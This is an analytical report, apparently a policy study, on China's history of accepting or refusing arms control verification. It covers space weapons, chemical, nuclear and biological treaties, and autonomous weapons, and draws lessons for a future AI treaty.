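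In 1962 American defence officials also had reason to keep inspectors away, because they feared that any inspection scheme would expose their first spy satellites, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). The United States kept the existence of the agency that ran those satellites secret for another 30 years. UNIDIR still ranks on-site activities as the most intrusive form of verification, and says they would require rules on access, confidentiality and the protection of proprietary information. China's reluctance to open its launch sites is therefore not unusual. It is also untested, because no other space power has recently made a serious offer to open its own sites in return.

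### How the talks stalled

In 1985 the Conference on Disarmament created a committee on space weapons, which met every year until 1994. NTI's *PAROS Treaty* reports that the United States refused to let the committee negotiate a treaty, and that its objections then kept the committee from meeting again. In 1990 the United States said it had not identified any practical arms control measures for space that a multilateral forum could deal with. In June 2006 Russia asked states with military space technology not to place weapons in orbit while a treaty was under discussion. Reaching Critical Will (2006) reports that the American delegation responded by openly declaring its right to keep developing such weapons.

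China also blocked progress. From the late 1990s, it refused to let the conference start talks on a treaty about material for nuclear bombs unless the conference negotiated on space as well, a condition it relaxed in 2003. Because the conference works by consensus, each side could block talks on the subject the other wanted to negotiate, and the conference negotiated nothing for most of this period.

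China and Russia then tried a smaller group. At the end of 2017 the General Assembly approved a Group of Governmental Experts to consider the elements of a binding treaty on space weapons. The 25 experts met in 2018 and 2019 and worked through a detailed draft report, but could not agree to adopt it. Chinese and Russian officials blamed only the United States, which had voted against creating the group.

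A second group with almost the same task did adopt a report by consensus, in August 2024. It was asked to consider and recommend "substantial elements" of a binding treaty, including a ban on placing weapons in space. The report covers verification and definitions together, under general considerations, according to the contents page in a student guide from WFUNA (2025), a federation of UN associations. The experts therefore agreed that verification belongs in the discussion of a future treaty. They did not choose a method, and the report did not commit China or any other country to accept inspectors.

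### The test of January 2007

On 11 January 2007 China used a missile to destroy one of its old weather satellites, Fengyun-1C, about 860 kilometres above the Earth. The collision produced more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. There is very little air at that height to slow them, so many will stay in orbit for decades. The Chinese government did not confirm the test for 12 days, then said that it was not aimed at any country and that China still opposed weapons in space.

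Hu had told the General Assembly in October 2004 that testing weapons in low orbits would "aggravate the already acute problem" of debris. His government carried out such a test 27 months later. The Outer Space Treaty also obliges states to consult others before any activity they have reason to believe could cause harmful interference, and China did not consult them. Su thinks the treaty does not forbid such tests, and at most limits their side effects and sets the procedure a state has to follow.

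Thirteen months after shooting down one of its own satellites in a test, China submitted a draft treaty that would have allowed the test. The 2008 draft forbade "hostile actions" against satellites, and the American delegation pointed out that a state which shoots down its own satellite is arguably not acting with hostility. The 2014 revision removed the ambiguity by limiting the ban on the use of force to satellites "under the jurisdiction and/or control of other States", so China could ratify the treaty and still repeat the test.

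The draft also suited China's military position. It would have barred the United States from placing missile defence interceptors in orbit but let China keep ground-based missiles of the kind it had just tested. Duan had written in 2005 that only one country was pursuing "space control", clearly meaning the United States. Beijing saw the draft as a limit on the more dangerous programme, while American officials thought China was trying to ban their future weapons and keep its own.

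The United States did not behave much better in the same period. On 20 February 2008, about a week after China and Russia presented their draft, a US Navy ship shot down a failing American spy satellite. The US government announced the plan in advance and said it wanted to prevent the satellite's toxic fuel from reaching the ground. It also chose a low altitude, so most of the debris soon burned up. But the operation showed that a missile defence interceptor could destroy a satellite, as critics of American missile defence had long said.

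### The European code and the vote of 2022

While the Geneva talks were stalled, the European Union proposed a voluntary code. Countries that subscribed would avoid damaging satellites or creating long-lived debris, notify each other of risky manoeuvres and share information on their space policies. The *Draft International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities* (2014), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), states that it aims for greater cooperation, openness and transparency. Each country would have decided how much to report, so the code would have stayed at level 1.

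China opposed the EU's space code mainly because the EU had written it and consulted other governments outside any UN negotiation. The Space Review's *The 2014 PPWT* notes that China and Russia submitted their revised treaty, the PPWT, two weeks after the last of those consultations. In July 2015 the EU invited governments to New York to negotiate a final version of the code. China joined Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa in insisting that any negotiation needed a UN mandate, and the meeting turned into an exchange of views. Critics of the code also disliked a clause that excused damage to satellites in self-defence, but the PPWT has a self-defence article of its own.

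China had earlier stayed out of the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary 2002 agreement under which states announce missile and space launches in advance. Subscribers can also invite each other to launch sites, as South Korea did in 2024. China announces some launches and has let foreigners visit its sites, but it prefers to decide case by case.

China showed its position most clearly on 7 December 2022, when it voted against a General Assembly resolution that called on states not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the Earth. The United States had proposed the resolution after promising that April to carry out no more such tests itself. The Assembly adopted it by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia, Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria also voted against it. India, which had destroyed one of its own satellites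 in 2019, abstained.

China objected that the resolution covered only one kind of test. States could still develop, produce and deploy the missiles and use them in a war. China also argued that the United States was giving up tests it no longer needed, since it had already shown that its weapons worked, and that the resolution would protect America's military advantage.

The criticism has some force, but it applies equally to the PPWT, which would have limited American plans more than Chinese ones. The resolution also avoided all the verification problems China and Russia had raised. Any country with decent radar can see a cloud of debris, and tracking data can usually establish whose missile caused it. A ban on destructive tests would need only level 2 verification, with no inspectors, no access to launch sites and hardly any new spending. China still declined, even though the resolution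 was not binding and China was not known to have destroyed another satellite since 2007. In this case China objected to the rule itself. A state that wanted to limit the arms race step by step would probably have accepted the resolution, or at least abstained as India did.

### Nuclear weapons in orbit

In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon that could disable many satellites in one explosion. Russia denied it. The United States and Japan then drafted a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit and called on states not to develop them for use there.

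When the Council voted on 24 April 2024, thirteen members supported the text, Russia vetoed it and China abstained. Before the vote, Russia and China had proposed an amendment to extend the text to weapons of every kind in space. Seven members supported the amendment, seven opposed it and one abstained, so it failed. China's representative said the resolution was incomplete without it. On 20 May Russia put forward its own resolution against all weapons in space. China voted for it, but it failed by the same vote.

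China's votes were consistent with the PPWT, which would cover every type of weapon in space. But the American-Japanese text did not conflict with that aim, and it concerned a rule China had already accepted when it joined the Outer Space Treaty. Abstaining was the mildest way to avoid embarrassing Russia, but it also distanced China slightly from Russia, which could have used a second vote against the text.

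The episode also weakened Duan's old argument for postponing verification. *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026), from the Geneva security policy centre GCSP, notes that the 1967 ban has no verification mechanism and calls this increasingly concerning. If Russia did launch such a satellite, other countries might struggle to prove what it carried. An inspector with a radiation detector at the launch site would have a much better chance of finding out.

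### The working group that runs until 2028

By the early 2020s, Britain and its allies wanted UN talks on space security to start with norms for responsible behaviour, while China and Russia wanted a binding treaty. China voted against creating an open-ended working group on norms but took part when it met in 2022 and 2023. The group ended without a report because Russia would not agree to one. *A Results-Oriented and Form-Flexible Approach to PAROS* (2025), published by the Vienna disarmament centre VCDNP, still credits the group with bringing more countries into the discussion and promoting the idea that voluntary and binding measures can complement each other.

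At the end of 2024 the General Assembly merged the two approaches into one working group, due to run until 2028. The group can discuss both norms and a treaty, and it works by consensus. It held its first session in April 2025. SIPRI's 2026 yearbook describes progress in the UN's space security forums as stalled. VCDNP considers the outlook for the traditional treaty route poor, and wants states to take any useful steps they can agree on, in any form.

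The United States now has even less reason to accept the PPWT. Its Golden Dome project, which President Donald Trump announced in 2025, is supposed to include missile interceptors in orbit, and the treaty would ban them. China therefore has more to gain from the treaty than it did in 2008. The Chinese government still supported the joint draft in its 2025 white paper.

That draft puts China's offer at level 1, with voluntary confidence-building measures and a duty to answer questions from a state that suspects a violation. Countries with good sensors could add level 2 by themselves. The draft would protect their satellites from attack, but it omits the ban on hiding things from those satellites that the 1988 principles recommend. China has not offered inspections at launch sites, even as an opening bid that the United States would have had to refuse in public.

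However, China has accepted one right to on-site visits in space. The Outer Space Treaty, which it joined in 1983, requires parties to open their stations and vehicles on the Moon to each other's representatives, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. No country has built a station there yet. China and Russia plan to build one in the 2030s, so China may be among the first to receive a request to visit.

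## Where China has let inspectors in: chemical weapons, nuclear safeguards and the test ban

In the cyber, telecom and space talks, no government got as far as negotiating access to a site in China. But China's record on older weapons shows that it does not reject intrusive verification on principle. Under the chemical weapons treaty, which took effect in 1997, international inspectors have visited Chinese sites about 25 times a year on average. China has also opened a few nuclear facilities to inspectors, and it has signed but not ratified a test-ban treaty that provides for inspections on demand. China bargained hard over the terms each time, and those terms are a better guide to what to expect from it in an AI treaty than the number of visits.

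### What inspectors check at a chemical plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. China signed it in January 1993 and ratified it in April 1997, just in time to become a founding member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate in The Hague.

Each member first declares any chemical weapons it has, any factories that once made them, and the industrial plants that handle relevant chemicals. The convention sorts these chemicals into three lists. The first includes sarin and other agents with almost no peaceful use. The second includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and ballpoint ink. The third includes phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. Members must also declare plants that make large amounts of ordinary organic chemicals,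 because some could switch to making weapons.

The OPCW then picks plants from the declaration and sends inspectors to see whether the declaration is accurate. It gives 48 hours' notice for plants that handle chemicals on the second list, and 120 hours for the third list and for ordinary plants. No country has to accept more than 20 visits a year to plants in these last two categories combined, however large its industry. The inspectors mainly check that a plant makes what its owner says it makes and is not producing warfare agents.

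Most of the inspections in China have been at industrial plants. Inspectors also visit former weapons factories, stores of abandoned weapons, and laboratories that make tiny amounts of warfare agents for defensive research. China has accepted level 3 on the five-level scale for more than 25 years, in an industry with many commercial secrets. This is the best single piece of evidence against the claim that China will never accept intrusive verification.

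But China had little military reason to keep these inspectors out. It declared some former production facilities and said it no longer had chemical weapons. The US government has said for years that it cannot tell whether China declared all of its past programme. Routine inspections cannot settle that question, because inspectors only go to places the country has declared. An AI treaty would have the same gap if inspectors could visit only declared data centres.

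### The right to inspect anywhere

To close this gap, the convention also provides for challenge inspections. In 1984 the United States proposed that inspectors be allowed to go anywhere at short notice, with no right of refusal. American officials later worried about their own secret military sites, and by 1991 the United States had backed away from the proposal. China was among the countries that wanted tighter limits on these inspections. It feared that accusers would use chemical weapons as a pretext to search unrelated military sites, and it wanted the OPCW's governing council to consider each request before inspectors set out.

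The final text gives the council a much weaker role than China wanted. Any member can request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused country gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands. The council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, and the accused country cannot vote.

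China ratified the convention anyway. It attached a statement that members must not abuse challenge inspections to harm security interests unrelated to chemical weapons.

China had the recent case of the *Yinhe* in mind. In the summer of 1993, before the convention took effect, the United States accused this Chinese container ship of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed it for weeks. Saudi officials finally searched the ship in the port of Dammam, with American technical experts present, and found none of the chemicals. The US government refused to apologise. Chinese officials still cite the case as proof that American intelligence is unreliable. But the search also cleared China of the charge, which its denials had failed to do.

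Once a challenge inspection starts, the country can protect its secrets through what the convention calls managed access. It may:

- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment or displays
- log off computers
- limit chemical tests to the presence or absence of listed chemicals
- let inspectors enter only some of the buildings, provided the inspectors choose which ones
- in exceptional cases, admit only certain inspectors to the most sensitive areas

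A country that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way. It can wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site. In that time it could hide documents or small equipment, but it would struggle to remove every trace of a chemical factory. The proposal to examine randomly chosen racks in an AI data centre applies a similar idea, although operators can delete data much faster than they can clean a factory.

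No country has ever requested a challenge inspection, so these rules have never been tested in a real case. A government that requests one risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and may have to reveal how it learned about the site. China has therefore agreed to level 4 but has never had to submit to it. The United States has accepted even less in practice, because a 1998 US law lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds.

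### Japan's abandoned weapons

China also wanted something from the convention that other great powers did not. At the end of the Second World War, the Japanese army left chemical weapons in China, many of them buried or dumped in rivers. China has estimated that there are about two million, and Japan several hundred thousand. Most are at Haerbaling, in the north-eastern province of Jilin. The weapons are still dangerous. In August 2003, construction workers in Qiqihar dug up drums of mustard gas, which killed one man and injured more than 40 others.

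During the negotiations, China pressed for a rule that a country must destroy any chemical weapons it has abandoned on another member's territory. China got this rule, and the country that left the weapons must also pay for the work and provide the experts and equipment. Japan accepted its responsibility in a 1999 agreement with China. The two countries have repeatedly extended the original 2007 deadline because the work has taken far longer than planned.

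China had to accept inspections at these sites too. It declares the weapons it finds, and the OPCW checks the declarations, storage and destruction. These inspections help hold Japan to its obligations, so China has a strong interest in letting inspectors see everything. China also regularly uses OPCW meetings to criticise Japan's slow progress.

The convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, which gave China, a large chemical exporter, a commercial reason to join. A more unusual benefit was Japan's obligation to destroy the chemical weapons it had abandoned in China, which China could not easily have secured alone. An AI treaty would need to offer China something comparable.

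### Safeguards in a country that has the bomb

Nuclear safeguards are the checks the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, uses to make sure nuclear material for power stations and research does not end up in bombs. The agency compares a country's records of its nuclear material with measurements on site, and uses seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires these checks only of members without nuclear weapons. The five countries it recognises as nuclear powers, including China, have each made a voluntary offer to accept them. China's took effect in 1989, three years before it joined the NPT. China gives the IAEA a list of civilian facilities, the agency chooses which to inspect, and China may remove a facility from the list. The agency has applied safeguards at only a few, including a research reactor and a uranium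 enrichment plant with Russian centrifuges.

Inspectors have good reasons to spend little time in China. An inspection in a non-nuclear state can reveal that it is building a bomb, but China is already known to have nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency can still use the visits to practise on modern equipment, and voluntary offers answer a complaint from other countries that only their nuclear industries bear the burden of inspection. The inspections do not limit China's arsenal or show how large it is.

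The IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol after discovering Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991. In most countries, it requires more information about nuclear work and lets inspectors visit places beyond the main declared facilities. China's version took effect in 2002, before that of any other nuclear power, but it is much narrower. It mainly requires China to report nuclear trade and joint projects with countries that do not have nuclear weapons. The IAEA can compare these reports with what those countries declare. The reports therefore help it check on other countries but reveal little about China's own military programme.

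China has been less consistent about voluntary reporting. For almost two decades it published annual figures for its civilian plutonium, as eight other countries do, but it stopped after reporting its holdings for the end of 2016. In October 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, complained that "a certain non-nuclear-weapon state" had large amounts of plutonium with no credible civilian use, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). He clearly meant Japan, which publishes its figures and has all its plutonium under IAEA safeguards. The two countries' legal obligations differ, because Japan has promised not to build nuclear weapons and China has not, but China has asked for strict scrutiny of a neighbour while withholding information it used to provide.

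### Thirty votes out of 51

Governments came closest to asking China for access to its most sensitive sites when they negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva from 1994 to 1996. China was still testing nuclear weapons during the talks. It carried out its last declared test on 29 July 1996 and announced a moratorium starting the next day.

The test ban treaty relies on a worldwide network of stations that monitor the ground, sea and air for explosions and sample the air for radioactive material. If a suspicious event occurs, a member can ask for an on-site inspection. China objected to both the evidence for such a request and the vote that would approve it.

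The United States wanted members to be able to use national technical means, such as their own satellites and sensors, as evidence. Few countries had good ones, and Chinese negotiators feared that the rule would favour the United States and legitimise spying. They preferred to rely on the international network and proposed giving it satellites of its own. The final treaty allows national technical means, but only if a country uses them consistently with international law, including respect for sovereignty. It does not mention human spies. When China signed, it declared that it opposed the use of espionage for verification.

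China wanted each inspection to require approval from two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member executive council, or 34 members. The draft under negotiation in June 1996 required only a simple majority, or 26. That August, China and the United States settled on 30, halfway between the two.

This is almost the reverse of the rule for chemical weapons:

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
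|---|---|---|
| What the council has to decide | Whether to stop the inspection | Whether to approve it |
| Votes needed | 31 of 41 to stop it | 30 of 51 to approve it |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| If the council is evenly split | The inspection goes ahead | There is no inspection |

China accepted inspections under both rules, but it gained much more protection in the test ban, which concerned a weapon it was keeping. An inspection of a country accused of a nuclear test would be blocked if just 22 council members voted no or abstained. If the council approved the inspection, the team could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, and the inspected country would have no veto. Such an inspection would be level 4, and it would be highly intrusive at a nuclear power's test site even with managed access.

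China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on the day it opened, 24 September 1996, but has never ratified it. Nor has the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force, says nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing, including Russia's, which Moscow withdrew in 2023. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports a UN warning that any new test could start another arms race. China's leaders may well be waiting for the United States to ratify first, but they have had 30 years to do so, and ratifying before the Americans would have had few drawbacks while the treaty was not in force.

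China agreed to host 11 monitoring stations and a laboratory for the test-ban treaty. Chinese staff operate the stations, which send their data abroad, so the arrangement goes somewhat further than outside monitoring but not as far as an inspection. The test-ban organisation certified the first Chinese station only at the end of 2016. In 2020, the US government accused China of "frequently blocking the flow of data" from its stations, in a finding quoted in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (Ford, 2026). The organisation said at the time that data had arrived without interruption since August 2019, after a break that began in 2018. Countries are not legally required to send data until the treaty enters into force, but the break showed that a government can switch off a monitoring system on its own territory when it likes.

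### A magnitude 2.75 tremor

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, says this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the test ban. DiNanno also said that China had prepared for tests equivalent to hundreds of tons of conventional explosive, and had hidden its testing through decoupling, a technique that muffles the seismic signal of an explosion.

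Decoupling means setting off an explosion inside a large underground cavity. Much of the energy goes into compressing the gas in the cavity rather than shaking the surrounding rock, so distant instruments record a much weaker signal.

Eleven days later, DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor from the Chinese test site at Lop Nur, about 450 miles away (Brumfiel 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). Ford reports that Yeaw estimated the tremor would correspond to a nuclear explosion of about 10 tons if the explosion was in direct contact with hard rock.

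If China used decoupling, the explosion could have been much larger. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences study, which found that a cavity in rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, and one in salt by a factor of 70. A tremor that looks like 10 tons could then have come from 200 to 400 tons in rock, or 700 tons in salt. Sources disagree about which figure fits Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, consider the area suitable because it is built into a salt lake, but Liang notes that China's earlier tests there were in granite and other rock.

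The seismic data are consistent with the American account, but also with many other explanations. The test-ban organisation (CTBTO) detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart", at coordinates roughly 60 kilometres apart. Its network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more, and both events were far below that. CTBTO concluded that it could not determine the cause with confidence from these data alone.

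The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR also looked for evidence of a test and found a signal from the region of Lop Nur at the time of the alleged test. Its pattern was consistent with an explosion, but earthquakes can look the same when only one good station records them. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

Rodgers and Bermudez of CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared satellite images of one group of tunnels taken on 26 March and 25 June 2020. They saw no significant change. But Lop Nur is large, and they note that China could have used another area or carried out a test that left no visible trace.

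In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026), the seismologist Ivan Kitov used a more sensitive method, in which a computer searches recordings for weak matches to the signals of past events. He applied it to three days of data from the region around the test site and found 30 possible events, where the official bulletin listed one. Two-thirds happened between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which suggests mining and other industry. He did not identify any of them as a nuclear test. He cautions that analysts still have to check the automatic results, and that a decoupled explosion could escape detection.

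Ford, who held DiNanno's post in the first Trump administration, finds the accusation highly credible. He argues that the officials are clearly relying on secret intelligence as well as seismic data, since they said, for example, that they knew the size of the test China was preparing. He adds that US intelligence reported explosive containment chambers at Lop Nur in 2019. His experience is relevant, but he is not neutral, because he has long recommended that the United States carry out small tests of its own.

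China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume testing. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries. This gave his officials a motive to accuse China, but it does not show that they were wrong. In *Holding the line* (2026), the state newspaper China Daily defends the moratorium on its 30th anniversary and praises China's "restraint, reliability, and responsibility".

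The accusation is unproven on the public evidence. Outside monitoring would almost certainly have detected a fully coupled explosion of more than about 500 tons, but it cannot distinguish a very small test from an earthquake or an industrial blast. The same gap in monitoring, on a much larger scale, divided American and Soviet negotiators in the early 1960s.

An on-site inspection soon after the event could have helped. Inspectors would have looked for radioactive xenon and argon, gases that a nuclear explosion produces and can seep up through cracks in rock. Most of this evidence from 2020 will have decayed by now. But no country can ask for an inspection until the treaty enters into force, and the accuser and the accused are both among the states preventing that.

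In October 2026 the US mission to the UN called the test ban an "unverifiable treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). At the same event Yeaw argued that the treaty's monitoring system could not verify a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. He is right about the smallest explosions, but the United States is trying to improve its ability to detect them. It set off conventional explosives underground on 30 September for that purpose, The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reports.

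### Why China stays out of three-way nuclear talks

China has accepted no verification of its nuclear arsenal. Since Trump's first term, the United States has asked it to join arms control talks with Russia. At a meeting in Vienna in June 2020, American officials put Chinese flags in front of empty seats to draw attention to China's absence. A Chinese official replied that China would gladly join if the United States cut its arsenal to the size of China's, but added that he knew this would not happen.

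In early 2025 China had about 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each had more than 5,000, including retired ones. According to the Chinese news site Guancha, the government holds that joining three-way talks at this stage would be unfair, unreasonable and unworkable for China. At the UN in October 2026, Li repeated that the state with the largest arsenal should make deep cuts first. His superior, Sun Xiaobo, blamed the arms control stalemate on American efforts to gain "absolute strategic advantages", according to Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026).

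The argument is a reasonable objection to equal limits, but it will weaken as China builds more weapons. Ford cites American projections that China will have about 1,500 warheads by 2035. The argument also does not explain why China refuses all inspections, because a country could admit inspectors without agreeing to the same limits as its rivals.

The United States and Russia have accepted nuclear inspections of a kind that China refuses. New START, their last nuclear treaty, allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers. For almost a decade, both countries let foreign officers count the warheads on selected missiles. The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. China's refusal to consider anything similar is therefore evidence about China, not just about how great powers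 behave. The two larger powers could take more risk, because each had so many weapons that the other could not have destroyed them all even with the information from inspections.

There are some signs of movement. In October 2026, CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites. According to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), one of CNN's sources said China had first raised the idea, with visits to nuclear laboratories in mind. Three days later, senior Chinese officials denied to the Arms Control Association that China had proposed any such visits. Before that denial, Guancha had presented the idea as a way to build trust, separate from disarmament.

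Rodgers and Bermudez now propose reciprocal visits to the American, Russian and Chinese test sites. Such visits would have a precedent in the 1990s, when scientists from American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories worked together on ways to guard and account for nuclear material. That cooperation ended in 1999, after a US congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. If hosts chose the buildings and the dates, the visits would reassure people less than a real inspection, but they would let each country practise hosting the others.

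China has offered a more limited kind of openness. In March 2026 it took diplomats from nearly 20 countries to 816, a disused nuclear site in Chongqing that was already a tourist attraction. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that Chinese experts took part in two UN expert groups on verifying nuclear disarmament, and that China has done its own research on methods and procedures. China has evidently prepared for possible inspections, at least technically, but it has not said when it would accept them.

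### The biological weapons protocol

China is more enthusiastic about checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. That treaty took effect in 1975, and China joined in 1984. It bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. A member can complain to the UN Security Council, where China and the other permanent members have vetoes.

Between 1995 and 2001, governments negotiated a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have required declarations from laboratories and factories, visits to some of them, and investigations of suspected violations. China supported a protocol but was wary of intrusive visits to sites not suspected of violations. It also used the talks to oppose Western export controls. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. The negotiations then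 collapsed, so we don't know whether China would have ratified the protocol.

Since then China has regularly called for a binding protocol, including in its 2025 white paper. The United States opposed new negotiations for most of that time. But in September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban with an AI verification system. He did not say how this would work.

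China's support for biological inspections is the clearest case in which it has asked for intrusive verification that another great power refused. But China gives up little by supporting inspections while the United States refuses them. The World Health Organization's (WHO) investigation into the origins of Covid-19 was a more practical test of Chinese openness about biology. China let an international team visit Wuhan early in 2021, including a short visit to the city's virology institute. But in July 2021 it rejected the WHO's plan for a second phase, which would have included audits of laboratories in the area. The WHO was not enforcing a weapons treaty, and the accusation that the virus came from a Chinese laboratory had made the subject very sensitive. Even so, inspectors under a biological protocol might want to enter the same kind of building, probably after a similar accusation.

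### What was in place when China said yes

Scholars know more about what China has done than about how its leaders weighed the risks. *China's Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Zhao, 2022) uses publicly available sources to describe mainstream Chinese thinking and practice. Zhao had presented the subject in December 2021 as a visiting scholar at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory (Sandia National Laboratories, *A discussion of China’s perspective on arms control verification*, 2022). Public sources can show which arguments Chinese officials and experts are willing to make in print, but not what the armed forces, which would have the most to lose from inspections, say in private.

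*China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) argues that China has historically preferred declarations, rules of behaviour and self-restraint, while the United States has given priority to numerical limits and detailed verification. That fits China's conduct on nuclear weapons and on space, where the treaty it drafted with Russia left verification for later. But it doesn't fit the Chemical Weapons Convention well, because China accepted both a complete ban and detailed inspections.

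The circumstances of each case help to explain the difference:

| | Did other great powers accept the same checks? | Did China rely on the weapon? | Who chose the sites? | Particular benefit for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical inspections | Yes, though the US kept a right to refuse challenges | No, by its own account | The OPCW, from China's declarations | Japan has to destroy its abandoned weapons |
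| Nuclear safeguards | Each nuclear power made its own offer | Yes, but its weapons were exempt | The IAEA, from China's list | Trust in its civilian nuclear trade |
| Test-ban inspections | On paper | Yes, but it had just finished testing | The accusing state, if 30 council members agreed | Limits on new American warheads |
| Inspections of nuclear forces | The US and Russia did, until 2020 | Yes | China never negotiated terms | Few, in the Chinese view |

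The inspectors China actually admitted were checking things it could show at little risk. Chemical inspectors visited an industry that, according to China, no longer served a weapons programme, and nuclear inspectors visited only civilian facilities. China also had rules to protect its secrets, and other countries accepted at least some inspection too. The chemical weapons treaty also helped China pursue a grievance against Japan.

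These conditions usually appeared together, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. Equal treatment was clearly not enough, because China could have sought a reciprocal arrangement for nuclear forces and did not. The test ban suggests that China can accept even challenge inspections near its nuclear weapons programme if the voting threshold for approving them is high enough. But China signed that treaty after completing its tests, and no inspector can come unless it ratifies.

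Advanced AI resembles the chemical industry in that private companies own most of the sites and civilians use most of the products. It also resembles nuclear weapons in that China has not given it up. Accepting inspections would mean opening up a technology that China expects both its economy and its armed forces to depend on.

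## Autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, longer than they have discussed limits on any other kind of AI. These weapons can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its rules on weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs are in five protocols, and China is a party to all five. The CCW's parties decide by consensus. The treaty has no inspectors, and a new protocol would probably not have added any.

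### A ban on use, but not on development

In December 2016 China supported a binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons, modelled on the 1995 protocol against lasers designed to blind people. In April 2018 it told the CCW's expert group that it wanted to negotiate a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Campaigners welcomed this, but the delegation said the ban would not cover developing or producing the weapons. On the same day, the Chinese air force published details of a competition for drone swarms.

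A ban on use is very hard to check. A state could legally build and store the weapons, much as the draft space treaty would let it store orbital weapons on the ground. A violation would happen only in war, and investigators would have to prove that no person had approved a particular strike. The evidence would mostly be in the attacker's own computers. Still, such a ban can be a sensible first step. States banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925 and did not agree on a full ban with inspections until the 1990s.

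In December 2021 China sent the CCW's members a position paper on all military uses of AI. China asked countries, especially the major powers, to develop military AI prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. It also said that weapons should stay under human control and that states should work towards common rules through broad participation. The paper contained no procedure for checking whether states did any of this. That same month the United States rejected a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and proposed a voluntary code of conduct, so China was still asking for more legal restrictions than the United States would accept.

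### Five conditions for an "unacceptable" weapon

In July 2022 China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into two classes, unacceptable and acceptable. Many governments want something similar, banning some systems and regulating the rest, so the effect of such a rule depends almost entirely on which weapons count as unacceptable. China listed five characteristics of an unacceptable system, which it had already used in 2018 to describe the weapons it had in mind. The table applies them to two real weapons and one that engineers could build with current technology.

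| Characteristic | Harpy, an Israeli drone that homes in on radars | Buried anti-personnel mine | Drone that finds tanks by itself, with an operator who can call it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality: it carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy: no human intervention or control during the whole task | Yes, after launch | Yes, once somebody has laid it | No |
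| Impossible to terminate: nobody can stop it once it has started | Probably, in early versions | Yes | No |
| Indiscriminate: it kills regardless of conditions, setting and target | No, it attacks only radars | Yes | No |
| Evolution: it learns by itself and exceeds human expectations | No | No | No, unless it keeps learning in the field |

None of them meets all five conditions. The mine comes closest, although it contains no AI. The Harpys that China bought from Israel in the 1990s would not meet all five either.

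China presumably meant a weapon to be unacceptable only if it had all of these features, since if one were enough, lethality alone would make every weapon unacceptable. The wording is ambiguous, however, because China wrote that unacceptable systems "include but are not limited to" these features. A weapon with all of them would attack anything, not respond to its owners and change its own behaviour. China would give up very little by banning such a weapon, because no competent army would want it and the law of armed conflict already forbids indiscriminate attacks.

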